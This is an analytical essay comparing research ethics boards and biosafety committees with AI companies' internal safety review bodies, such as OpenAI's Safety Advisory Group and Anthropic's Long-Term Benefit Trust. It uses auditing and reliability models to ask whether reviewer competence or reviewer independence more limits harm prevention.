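# Competence and independence in the internal bodies that review AI safety decisions

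## What internal review bodies do and who sits on them

An internal review body is a group inside an organisation that examines a proposed project or release for possible harm, then approves, changes or refuses it, or advises whoever decides. Universities and hospitals have run such bodies for about half a century, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now have their own. When one of these bodies lets a serious harm through, its members may have failed to recognise the harm, or they may not have been free to report it and have someone act on it. Which reason is more common affects where to spend money and effort, because the first calls for better training and the second for protecting reviewers from pressure.

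### One submission, from filing to monitoring

A hospital researcher who wants to test a higher dose of a blood thinner in patients over 75 files a protocol (the plan of the study), a consent form and a summary of what earlier trials found. Nearly everything the reviewers will know about the study starts from these documents, and the researcher who wrote them wants the study approved.

An administrator checks that the file is complete and decides what kind of review it needs. Under US rules, some low-risk research is exempt, a single experienced member can approve some other studies, and the rest, including this trial, goes to the full committee. A mistake in this sorting can matter as much as a mistaken vote, since the full committee never debates a study that the office has exempted or sent to a single member.

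On many committees, one or two members then read the whole file closely while the others rely mostly on a summary. If the close readers don't know much about bleeding in old age, the chair can ask a haematologist for help. At the meeting, the close readers present the study and the other members ask questions. Some of these go back to the researcher, such as how often she will test kidney function and who will stop the trial if patients start to bleed. Then the members vote. Committees seldom refuse a study outright, and far more often approve it on condition that the researcher changes something.

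After approval, the researcher has to report unexpected injuries and ask the committee again before changing the plan. The committee normally reviews a trial of this kind at least once a year, and it can suspend the trial at any point.

The paperwork seldom shows why a review went wrong, because the minutes are the same whether a member missed a bleeding risk or saw it and kept quiet.

### Research ethics boards and biosafety committees

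The committee in this example is an institutional review board (IRB), the US name for a body that must approve research on human subjects. Other countries call it a research ethics board or committee. Its membership rules come from the Common Rule, a regulation shared by most federal agencies that fund such research. An IRB needs at least five members of varied backgrounds, including at least one whose concerns are mainly scientific, at least one whose concerns are mainly non-scientific, and at least one who has no other tie to the institution. One person can fill the last two places, so a board can legally have a single outsider who is also its only layperson.

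A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may take no other part in the review. When a study requires knowledge the board lacks, the board may invite consultants, who advise but do not vote. The Common Rule requires the members to have enough experience and expertise between them to review the institution's usual research, but the institution judges how much is enough, and no member has to pass a test. The institution must keep a list of members with their degrees, relevant experience and any employment ties to the institution.

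An IRB's refusal of a study has authority, meaning the power to have a finding acted on. University or hospital officials may not approve a study that the IRB has refused, though they may stop one that it has approved.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with engineered genetic material, such as an experiment that inserts a new gene into a virus. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, sets the rules for IBCs in guidelines that bind institutions taking its money for this kind of work. Like an IRB, an IBC needs at least five members, but the required expertise is more specific. Together the members must know the technology and be able to assess an experiment's safety and any risk it poses to public health or the environment. Laboratories that work at high containment levels, or with large volumes, must add a biological safety officer.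 Two members must represent the surrounding community and have no affiliation with the institution apart from the committee. As on an IRB, members stay out of decisions on their own projects.

The IBC screens experiments by type. Riskier ones need approval before they start, some lower-risk ones may begin once the researcher has notified the committee, and others are exempt. Institutions send NIH a yearly roster with a biographical sketch of every member, so someone outside the institution can at least see what expertise each member is supposed to have.

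### Review bodies at AI companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that accountability is a shared feature, with developers intending some internal and external oversight of whether they follow their policies. The oversight arrangements differ a good deal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's chain of decision in some detail. It covers three areas in which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a High threshold, at which a model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it needs them during development too.

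A release then goes through stages much like those of the drug trial. Staff run automated tests on the model, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold, and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The SAG can conclude that the model is below or above the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. A model above the threshold also gets a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could occur, what protections are in place, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG may also ask an independent expert for an opinion on the evidence, but it is not required to. It then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

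"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the decision. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for renewable one-year terms and picks its chair. It can reject the group's advice or decide without the group's participation, so that the SAG cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

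One argument for this design is that somebody has to answer for a release, and a company may reasonably want to act quickly when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. But the design also lets leadership release a model against the SAG's advice, whereas no university official can let a study go ahead after an IRB has rejected it. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends first that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group.

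The SAG has some power of its own. It approves the threat models, which describe how a harm could happen and are the starting point for the tests. It also makes the final decision in doubtful cases about whether a model falls under the framework, which is the equivalent of screening at an IRB.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 responds to legal duties in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower threshold for harm than the 2025 framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it covers harmful manipulation, which the older framework leaves out. For European purposes, it gives oversight to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI still refers readers to the 2025 framework for the chain of decision, which the new document does not replace. The 2025 framework may itself soon be replaced, since OpenAI was preparing another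 version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and prepared the SAG's evidence, and divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. It told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that different senior people are now responsible for different risks. Constantin worries that no single team sees all the risks together. If so, the SAG may be one of the few places where anyone does, which makes its members' work more demanding.

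Anthropic's central document is the Risk Report, in which the company sets out the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. The August *Risk Report* (2026) argues its case on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) through a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One section covers the review that precedes internal deployment, and another covers a review of the risk assessment conducted by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

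Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the CEO and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0, from 2026, gives a larger role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the Trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report when the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, roughly the argument that a model adds little to the danger already present from other developers' models. This amounts to a narrow veto. In other cases the report is mainly informational, and Anthropic can use it to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high while still proceeding.

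Anthropic has since widened the Trust's role. According to Anthropic's list of updates, version 3.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in April 2026, let the Trust request external review of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has separate subsections on how to select external reviewers and what access they get. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed that version as the newest in December.

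The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to the IRB model on paper. Once a model reaches one of the framework's capability levels, the company can't release it generally until a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company named several internal councils that might approve its response to such a model, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, relies more on executives than on a committee. Staff send the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, who make the final decision, subject to internal audit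 and board oversight.

Companies publish little about the qualifications of the people who review safety decisions. OpenAI promises "a diversity of perspectives" on the SAG but lists no expertise that members must have. The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and Microsoft list none for their internal decision-makers either. An outsider could not tell from these documents whether anyone involved in these decisions can interpret a virology experiment or spot a badly designed test of a model's hacking ability.

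### Where the comparison with IRBs and IBCs breaks

All these bodies judge harms that have not happened yet, using evidence prepared by people with a stake in the decision. The older committees are therefore worth studying, because they have a much longer record. They also differ from AI review bodies in several ways, which limits how well their lessons apply.

No common legal rule governs who sits on an AI company's review body. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the two regimes that OpenAI names in its legal framework, call on companies to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Neither sets a minimum number of members, a mix of expertise or a share of outsiders for the group that reviews a release. One company may therefore use a standing committee and another a couple of executives, and findings about five-person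 boards with a guaranteed layperson apply only loosely to either. AI review bodies are also harder to compare, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. The United States has roughly two thousand IRBs, enough for researchers to compare how different boards treat the same study.

AI models also change more than drugs do. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a model's usable abilities can keep growing after testing ends, as people find better tools and instructions for it. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound. New categories of danger can also arrive within two terms of SAG membership. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level in any area. In November 2026 it released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, that meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to the company's own assessment as quoted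 by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. SAG members' knowledge can therefore go out of date much faster than an IRB member's knowledge of consent forms or bleeding risks.

An IRB reviews a trial before it starts, whereas much of the review at AI companies developed around release, when the model already exists and staff may already be using it. OpenAI has begun to move its checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, with a review before a model moves from one to the next. Two months earlier, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety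 case, but OpenAI called that standard aspirational and was still writing the framework for it.

Both IRBs and the SAG include reviewers who are paid by the organisations whose work they review. Most IRB members work for the institution that wants the grant, and some IRBs are businesses that live on fees from trial sponsors. But a professor's salary rarely depends on one study, and every IRB and IBC has to include somebody from outside. The SAG's members, by contrast, are leaders of the company that profits from the release, and the executive they advise decides each year whether to reappoint them. OpenAI did bring in four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models and safeguards from within. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, includes protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the handling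 of disputes. The assessors can add knowledge and some independence to the evidence, but under the 2025 framework the SAG itself still consists of insiders.

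## What competence and independence mean, and what would make one the bottleneck

Financial auditing has a version of this problem, because a company hires and pays the auditor who checks its accounts, and investors rely on the result without being able to watch the work. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the joint probability, as judged by the market, that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it. An auditor who finds 60% of breaches and reports half of those scores 0.3, as does one who finds 30% and reports them all.

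*Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, names DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited in the field. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, equates better audits with greater assurance that the financial reports are good. *The State of Audit Quality*, by Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), also puts the result first, and found that members of company audit committees value accuracy most. Definitions based on results are useful for ranking auditors, but DeAngelo's split is more useful for deciding what to fix when an auditor does badly.

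DeAngelo's own theory was mainly about whether auditors report the breaches they find. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarizes her argument that a large firm has more reason to stay honest because it could lose its many other clients if it were caught bending the truth to please one. The paper calls her link between what a firm stands to lose and its chance of discovering a breach "very vague". The fear of losing clients can explain why an auditor reports fraud, but it explains much less about how the auditor finds it. An internal review body has only one client, so it lacks even this incentive to be honest.

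### From two chances to four

Reviewers at an AI company depend on staff to send them the evidence and on executives to act on their advice. DeAngelo's two chances therefore need one more at each end:

P(harm prevented) = i × d × r × a

Here i is the chance that evidence of a harm reaches the reviewers, d is the chance that they recognise the harm once they have that evidence, r is the chance that they report a harm they have recognised, and a is the chance that the company acts on their report. Each factor corresponds to a different failure, and the blood-thinner trial from the previous section can illustrate all of them.

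| Factor | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| i | Information failure | The researcher's summary leaves out an early trial in which patients bled |
| d | Detection failure | The board has the kidney results, and nobody sees that they make the dose dangerous |
| r | Reporting failure | A member sees the danger and lets it pass, because the researcher heads her department |
| a | Authority failure | The board demands a lower dose, and the researcher gives the higher one anyway |

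Competence mostly determines d, and independence mostly determines r. Competence also affects i somewhat, because a good reviewer notices when a file is missing something and asks for it.

The formula covers only harmful submissions, so a board that refuses everything gets a perfect d. Woodhead (1997) made a similar complaint in *The other audit risk* about the multiplicative model behind US and UK auditing standards, which includes the risk of accepting wrong figures but omits the risk of rejecting sound ones. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of harmless submissions that reviewers flag. Suppose ten submissions in a thousand are harmful and a board flags eight of them. The board is still useful if it also flags 50 harmless ones, but if it flags 500, executives will soon ignore it, which lowers a.

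### Where an improvement gains most

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a review body has i = 0.8, d = 0.3, r = 0.8 and a = 0.8. The product is 0.154, so the body prevents about 15 of every 100 serious harms. Evidence on 80 of the 100 reaches the reviewers, who recognise 24 and miss 56. They report 19 of the 24, and the company acts on 15.

Raising d by 0.1 lifts the product to 0.205, which is about five more harms prevented per hundred. Raising r by 0.1 lifts it to 0.173, or about two more. Better detection helps more here because the reviewers already report most of what they recognise, and greater willingness to report can only help with the 24 harms they have noticed.

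Swapping the two values, so that d = 0.8 and r = 0.3, leaves the product at 0.154 but reverses the ranking. Raising d by 0.1 now gives 0.173, while raising r by 0.1 gives 0.205. Two bodies with the same record of preventing harm can therefore need different improvements, with one gaining more from a higher d and the other from a higher r.

Reliability engineers have the same result for machines. Rausand's lecture slides, *Component Importance*, measure a component's importance by how fast the system's reliability changes as that component improves, with the others held constant. In the original example, this rate is i × r × a, or 0.512, for d and i × d × a, or 0.192, for r. When a system needs every component to work, the least reliable one has the largest rate.

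The rule changes when either of two reviewers could stop a harm alone. In that case, by Rausand's measure, improving the better one helps more. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of harms and another, working independently, catches 30%, so that together they catch 72%. Raising the better reviewer to 70% brings the total to 79%, while raising the weaker one to 40% brings it to only 76%. This could matter for a company that has both a standing committee and outside assessors, if each can actually stop a release.

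A bottleneck here means the condition whose improvement would prevent the most additional harm for a given cost, so the comparison also has to include cost. Suppose that, at the original values, training that raises d by 0.1 costs $1 million and job protections that raise r by 0.1 cost $300,000. Training then prevents additional harms at a rate of 5.1 per hundred for each million dollars, and the protections at a rate of 6.4. Independence would be the bottleneck even though d is far lower than r. With these values, training is the better purchase only if raising d by 0.1 costs less than about 2.7 times as much as raising r by 0.1.

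How much each factor can be improved also matters. Rausand points out that nobody can make a component perfect, and suggests comparing realistic improvements. If the best training moves d only from 0.30 to 0.35, the product becomes 0.179. If good protections move r from 0.80 to 0.95, it becomes 0.182, which is nearly the same. Anyone who calls competence the bottleneck is therefore making a claim about what improvements cost and how large they can be, as well as about how bad reviewers are now.

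### What a competent reviewer can do

Competence is the ability to recognise a material harm from the evidence supplied and to ask for missing evidence. A reviewer may be strong in some of its parts and weak in others.

The most obvious part of competence is subject knowledge. Someone on the hospital board has to know that ageing kidneys may clear a drug slowly, and someone reviewing an AI model's biology results has to know which steps in growing a virus are hard for a beginner.

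Knowledge of method means knowing what a test can show. A haematologist may know a great deal about bleeding and still overlook that a trial of 200 people will probably miss a bleed that occurs in one patient in 500. Similarly, a model that fails a hacking test may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools and too little time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to license outside bodies that check AI systems, notes that a method may not support a claim even when the evaluator applies it properly.

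A reviewer also needs to foresee how people will use a drug or a model after testing. The trial's nurses will test each patient's kidneys every two weeks, but a busy family doctor who later prescribes the same dose may not. Similarly, an AI company's testers examine a model with the tools they gave it, but users will connect it to other tools.

No committee knows everything, so a reviewer must be able to tell when to call an expert. Kalkar and colleagues would approve outside bodies only for defined categories of work, so that a body qualified to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess a model's hacking ability. A board that knows its limits may recognise more harms than a more knowledgeable board that doesn't. But knowing one's limits is not enough, because a reviewer has to notice something odd before she can ask anyone about it.

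Experience on a review committee is a poor substitute for any of this, because a person can approve hundreds of studies over ten years without acquiring any expertise in the field. For *Reasoning "Uncharted Territory"*, Sellers, Samuel and Derrick (2019) interviewed 19 members of research ethics committees at British universities about studies that use social media. They use Collins and Evans's distinction between contributory expertise, which comes from doing the work first-hand, and interactional expertise, which is enough familiarity with a field's literature to discuss it properly. Collins and Evans treat interactional expertise as the minimum for judging work in the field. One committee member belonged to an association of internet researchers but was "mostly an observer" and claimed no relevant expertise.

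Researchers who study competence often have to use rough substitutes for it. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) used the average hourly rate in the budget for internal audit, the department that checks a company's controls from within. Pay probably reflects skill to some extent, but it also reflects the local cost of living. A more direct way to estimate d is a seeded test, which plants known flaws in the material reviewers receive.

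### What an independent reviewer is free from

Independence is freedom from ties and pressures that would distort what a reviewer looks for, concludes or reports. People usually think first of financial ties, such as a salary, a fee or shares that gain value when a model ships.

Reviewers can face career pressure even when nobody offers them money. Abbott and colleagues describe two forms of it in internal audit. Some companies use the department as a training ground for future managers, which gives auditors a reason to please the executives they hope to join. Others outsource much of the work, which makes staff auditors worry about their jobs. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group face similar pressure because the leadership they advise decides each year whether to reappoint them.

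Social ties are harder to list on a disclosure form. Kalkar and colleagues quote earlier work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that found "cultural or social entanglement" between AI evaluators and employees of the companies they evaluate. The two groups also tend to share a school of thought about AI risk, which bears on intellectual independence. An assessor who takes no money from a developer may still share its assumptions about which dangers are worth testing for. Every reviewer has opinions, and Kalkar and colleagues want reviewers whose opinions don't decide the finding in advance.

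A reviewer can be independent in one respect but not in another. A retired engineer who owns company shares has a financial interest but no career left to protect. A ban on shareholding would address that interest, but it wouldn't affect a young evaluator at a charity who owns no shares and hopes for a job at the company next year.

Organisation charts are weak evidence of independence. In earlier research that Abbott and colleagues cite, 96% of chief internal auditors agreed that they reported to the board's audit committee, which is supposed to shield them from management. Because nearly all of them report this way, the reporting line can't explain why some internal audit departments are more independent than others. Abbott and colleagues therefore measured how much influence the committee had over internal audit compared with how much management had.

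Authority is separate from independence. A panel of professors with no ties to a developer may have no power to delay a release, while a chief executive with a large shareholding can cancel it. Taking away OpenAI leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group would raise a, but it would raise r only if members currently hold back because they expect leadership to ignore them. Authority and independence can also be separated on purpose. Kalkar and colleagues want outside verifiers to judge whether a system meets set requirements, and others to decide which risks call for regulation.

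### A skilled board on the payroll and a free board of laypeople

Suppose one company's review board consists of five excellent specialists, whom the company pays and can dismiss at will. Another company's board consists of five members of the public who know nothing about AI, chosen by lot and paid by a charity. For both boards, i and a are 0.8. The specialists recognise 80% of harms and report 30% of those they recognise, while the laypeople recognise 10% and report all of those.

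The specialists prevent about 15 harms in a hundred and the laypeople about six. The specialists prevent more unless r falls below 0.125, which would mean they keep quiet about more than seven in every eight harms they recognise. On these numbers, a compromised expert prevents more harm than an honest amateur unless the compromise is severe. The formula leaves out the risk that approval by five famous specialists will reassure outsiders who would otherwise have asked questions.

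Both boards are also less clear-cut than they look. A company salary makes the specialists less independent only if it biases their judgment. With five-year contracts that nobody can cancel, they might report nearly everything. The laypeople can't interpret the test results, so they need someone to explain them, most obviously the company's own staff. Their conclusions would then come largely from the people they are supposed to check, no matter who pays the laypeople.

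Competence also depends on the type of harm. A parent on the lay board may notice sooner than any virologist that a chatbot's manner would be bad for a lonely 13-year-old. A single value of d for a whole board hides these differences, so it is safer to estimate d separately for each type of harm.

### The case for competence as the bottleneck

The competence thesis is the claim that improving reviewers' competence would prevent more harm, for the same cost, than making them more independent. It rests on four premises:

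1. Most failures of review bodies are detection failures.
2. Bodies that are independent but unskilled do no better than dependent ones.
3. Institutions can raise reviewers' skill at an acceptable cost.
4. More independence does little to raise d.

Counting failures can make earlier steps look worse than later ones because earlier steps handle more harms. If a board has i and a at 0.8 and both d and r at 0.5, 80 of every 100 harms reach it. It misses 40 of these, recognises the other 40 and fails to report 20 of those. Detection failures outnumber reporting failures two to one, yet raising d or r by 0.1 would bring the same gain. It is fairer to compare the share of harms that reviewers miss when they have the evidence with the share they suppress after recognising them.

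It is also hard to tell whether a real case was a detection failure or a reporting failure. A member who kept quiet has a reason to say afterwards that she missed the problem, so some reporting failures will look like detection failures. Press accounts are biased the other way, because a silenced reviewer may talk to a journalist, while a reviewer who noticed nothing has nothing to disclose.

The claim about independent but unskilled bodies has some support from Abbott and colleagues, who surveyed 189 chief internal auditors at large US companies about the 2009 financial year. They compared the answers with signs of poor financial reporting, such as abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments larger than expected for a company's business. Earlier research had added competence and independence scores together, so that more of one could make up for less of the other, and had found mixed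 results. Abbott and colleagues found that internal audit needed both to be effective. This suggests that a board of honest but unskilled people would not work well, and neither would trained reviewers who are afraid of management. The second point is the main objection to treating this premise as an argument for competence alone.

*Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality* uses career data from LinkedIn to link more experience, more education and larger internal audit teams to fewer misstatements in companies' accounts. It also finds that companies respond to misstatements by investing in these things, so they evidently think competence is worth paying for. The link to fewer misstatements might partly exist because careful companies both hire good auditors and keep good books.

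An AI company may find skill harder to buy. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of the leading developers. A company that hires in a hurry may therefore get reviewers who have the right knowledge but are too close to those developers. There are also no established criteria or institutions for certifying evaluators, so the company can't easily tell how good a candidate is. Whether the cost of hiring skilled reviewers is acceptable should be judged against what the company would give up to make reviewers independent. Giving reviewers fixed terms takes hardly any money, but it reduces executives' control, which they may mind more than the expense.

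The last premise is plausible, since a reviewer who can't interpret a virology experiment won't learn to do so by leaving the company's payroll. But dependence can affect how hard a reviewer looks. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats competence and independence as distinct but "not totally separate", because an auditor may decide not to look for problems that he does not wish to report. *Do Auditor Advocacy Attitudes Impede Audit Objectivity?* (2017) provides some experimental support. Among 60 auditors from the four largest firms, attitudes towards taking the client's side affected how they searched for evidence. If the same happens in safety review, making reviewers more independent will help them find more problems even if they learn nothing new.

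### When one factor moves another

Even a small effect of this kind could reverse the ranking in the original example. Suppose that job protections add no knowledge but raise r from 0.8 to 0.9, and that d rises from 0.30 to 0.36 because reviewers look harder when they no longer fear what they might find. The product is then 0.207, slightly higher than the 0.205 from raising d by 0.1 through training.

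Auditors have argued about a similar problem. Their standard risk model multiplies the chance that an error arises by the chances that the company's own controls and then the auditor fail to catch it. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, report the criticism that multiplying the risks suggests they are independent. They gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases and found that judgments of the risk of error and of weak controls tended to rise and fall together. This is evidence about how auditors think, not about how errors arise. But Rausand sets the same limit for machines, where the measure of importance doesn't hold if components depend on each other.

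The four-factor formula is still correct as arithmetic, because each factor is defined as a chance given that the earlier steps succeeded. But it may not be possible to raise d by 0.1 without changing r.

Rules meant to keep auditors honest may also make them less able. *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality* (Gao and Zhang, 2017) shows this with a formal model. In the model, auditors have to pay for a failed audit only some of the time, so those who expect to escape paying do too little work. A standard that sets a minimum amount of work makes them do more, but it also limits auditors who can tell where the risks are and would put their effort there. Their expertise becomes less valuable, so they acquire less of it. A higher minimum improves the quality of simple audits. It also improves complex audits at first, but can make them worse in the long run.

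Arruñada also gives a reason for caution, which is that an auditor who fears punishment will rely on facts that would stand up in court and leave out impressions she can't prove, even informative ones. Knechel (2016), in *Audit Quality and Regulation*, also expects unintended costs to offset part of the benefit of audit regulation. None of this work is about AI, but reviewing a frontier model is surely a complex task in Gao and Zhang's sense. A company that answers doubts about its reviewers' honesty with a long compulsory checklist could end up with reviewers who are good at completing the checklist but not at judging whether a model is safe.

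Choosing to look for evidence can also weaken people's response to it. *Does Seeking Audit Evidence Impede the Willingness to Impose Audit Adjustments?* (Kachelmeier and Rimkus, 2022) reports two experiments comparing people who chose to acquire evidence with people who received the same evidence without investigating. Those who chose to acquire it adjusted less for the risk it revealed. If reviewers behave the same way, training them to look for evidence could raise d but weaken their response. A trial of any reform should therefore measure how many harms the whole process stops, as well as the factor the reform was meant to improve.

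### Harms that nobody could have foreseen

Some harms come from neither a lack of competence nor a lack of independence. Suppose the blood thinner turns out to react with a common painkiller in a way that no earlier study had hinted at. Even a highly skilled and independent board would have approved the trial, so neither training nor job protection would have helped.

Unforeseeable harms reduce the benefit of improving d and r by the same proportion, so they don't change which is better to improve, but they do make d look lower than it is. Suppose reviewers had all the available evidence on 100 harms and recognised 30. Their d looks like 0.3. If 30 of the harms they missed were unforeseeable, they recognised 30 of the 70 foreseeable harms, and d is about 0.43. Counting unforeseeable harms as detection failures therefore makes the case for training look stronger than it is.

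Unforeseeable harm also has different remedies, such as releasing a product in stages, watching what happens and being able to withdraw it. Kalkar and colleagues make the related argument that verification of AI systems should continue after release, because the systems change and a single check goes out of date.

Deciding which harms belong in this group is hard because almost any accident looks predictable afterwards, while a board that missed something will be tempted to say that nobody could have known. A workable test is to ask what a competent reviewer would have recognised on the day of the decision, using the same file and anything else she could reasonably have requested.

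## What research ethics boards miss, and why

No US agency has an estimate of d, the chance of recognising a harm, for research ethics boards, although their long record should make d easier to estimate for them than for any other review body. The available evidence is mostly interviews, surveys and a few failures that investigators later examined in detail.

### Too many studies in too little time

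The Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services, gave an early official warning in *Institutional Review Boards* (1998). The department funds and regulates much of US medical research. The office's staff talked to representatives of about 75 institutional review boards (IRBs), visited boards at six large academic health centres and sat in on meetings. They concluded that IRBs "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise".

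At the centres visited, the number of new studies had risen by an average of 42% in five years, and some boards now handled more than 2,000 protocols. A recent meeting typically lasted about two and a half hours and covered 18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 changes to approved studies and 21 reports of harm to subjects. That left roughly 100 seconds for each of the 91 items, or about eight minutes for each new study if the members had discussed nothing else.

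Some boards discussed a study little or not at all unless a member assigned to read it closely raised a concern. A board of 15 that works this way catches about as many problems as its assigned readers do. Checks on studies already under way were even less thorough. One member told the inspectors that he went through the yearly summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if none had.

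The inspectors found that many boards lacked the scientific knowledge to assess some studies, especially those using new techniques such as gene testing. Boards could bring in consultants, but this cost money and slowed the review further. New members usually learned by reading a stack of material and doing the job. In a 1995 survey of 172 university boards, a quarter offered no training, and the great majority offered less than four hours.

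Lack of time and lack of skill both make a board more likely to miss problems, but they need different remedies. A haematologist with eight minutes may miss a bleeding risk that she would have found in an hour. A course on bleeding would not help her, but more members, more staff or fewer trivial agenda items might. Evidence that boards overlook problems therefore supports the competence thesis less than it first appears to, because members had the skill to catch some of the problems they missed.

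The inspectors also criticised boards' lack of independence, since some sat in the offices that bring in research money and many had only one or two outside members. They did not try to rank these causes. In an earlier inquiry into trials of four medical devices, the same office had found clear failures of board authority. One research team implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had approved, and another study continued for six weeks after the board had suspended it.

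The HHS Office of Inspector General did not audit boards' decisions or claim that harm to subjects was widespread. An association of ethics reviewers and an association of medical colleges thought some of its wording was alarmist. Nearly two years later, the office reported that few of its proposed reforms had happened, according to CancerNetwork.

### Inspections that check procedure

When the inspectors asked board members why they thought their boards worked well, almost all pointed to the lack of serious complaints. This is poor evidence, because a patient harmed by an overlooked risk may never learn that a board had the chance to notice it.

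The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found much the same gap a quarter of a century later. Its *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counts about 2,300 boards in the United States, run by about 1,800 organisations. Two federal agencies inspect them. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research that the Department of Health and Human Services funds or conducts, aims for three or four routine inspections a year. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees trials of drugs and devices, averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. At that rate, the FDA would need about 17 years to inspect 2,300 boards once, although not all of them review products it regulates.

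These visits test whether a board follows the rules. An inspector can confirm that enough members attended a meeting without finding out whether any of them understood the study. Neither agency has assessed how well boards protect people, partly because nobody has a validated measure and partly because boards are only one of several safeguards. GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure effectiveness, and HHS agreed.

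### What board members believe about their own expertise

Without a measure of results, researchers have mostly asked people involved in reviews what they think. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 studies of who sits on boards, what members know and how they are trained. Twenty-one dealt with scientific expertise.

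Only a minority of these studies found that boards generally lacked the range of expertise their job required. Many more found that boards had trouble with unfamiliar or complex work. A board used to clinical trials might struggle with social science, and boards were also weak on research with children, mental health, data science, neuroscience and new technologies. A board may therefore review a hospital's ordinary trials adequately but review the first study of a new kind poorly. Frontier AI models resemble the new kind, so we can infer little from adequate reviews of routine drug trials about how well anyone will review a model.

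Outside experts could fill these gaps, and boards that used them found them helpful, but Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence on how often boards use them. Several studies also described scientists dominating the discussion. Lay members often concentrated on the consent form and deferred to the scientists on everything else. A layperson who notices something odd may therefore not report it, even when no money is involved, because they assume the scientists have already thought of it. One study compared lay board members with members of community advisory boards, who advise researchers on behalf of local people. The lay board members thought they lacked expertise, while the community advisers considered themselves experts on their own communities.

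Nineteen of the 38 studies were surveys and 13 were interview studies. Neither method can show how many harms a board misses, because a member can't report a danger she never noticed. The boards that miss the most might be satisfied with their expertise. Researchers' complaints can make a board look worse than it is, since a neuroscientist who thinks the board doesn't understand her field may just resent having to change her study. The finding that few boards are generally unfit therefore reflects people's confidence in the boards. A seeded test would give a better estimate of d.

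Another approach is to ask many reviewers about the same case and see whether they agree. Shah and colleagues did this in 2004 in a telephone survey of 188 chairs of US boards, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They described procedures that a study might carry out on children and asked whether each one counted under the federal rules as minimal risk, a minor increase over minimal risk or anything greater. The category matters because a local board generally can't approve a study that exposes healthy children to more than minimal risk without benefit to them.

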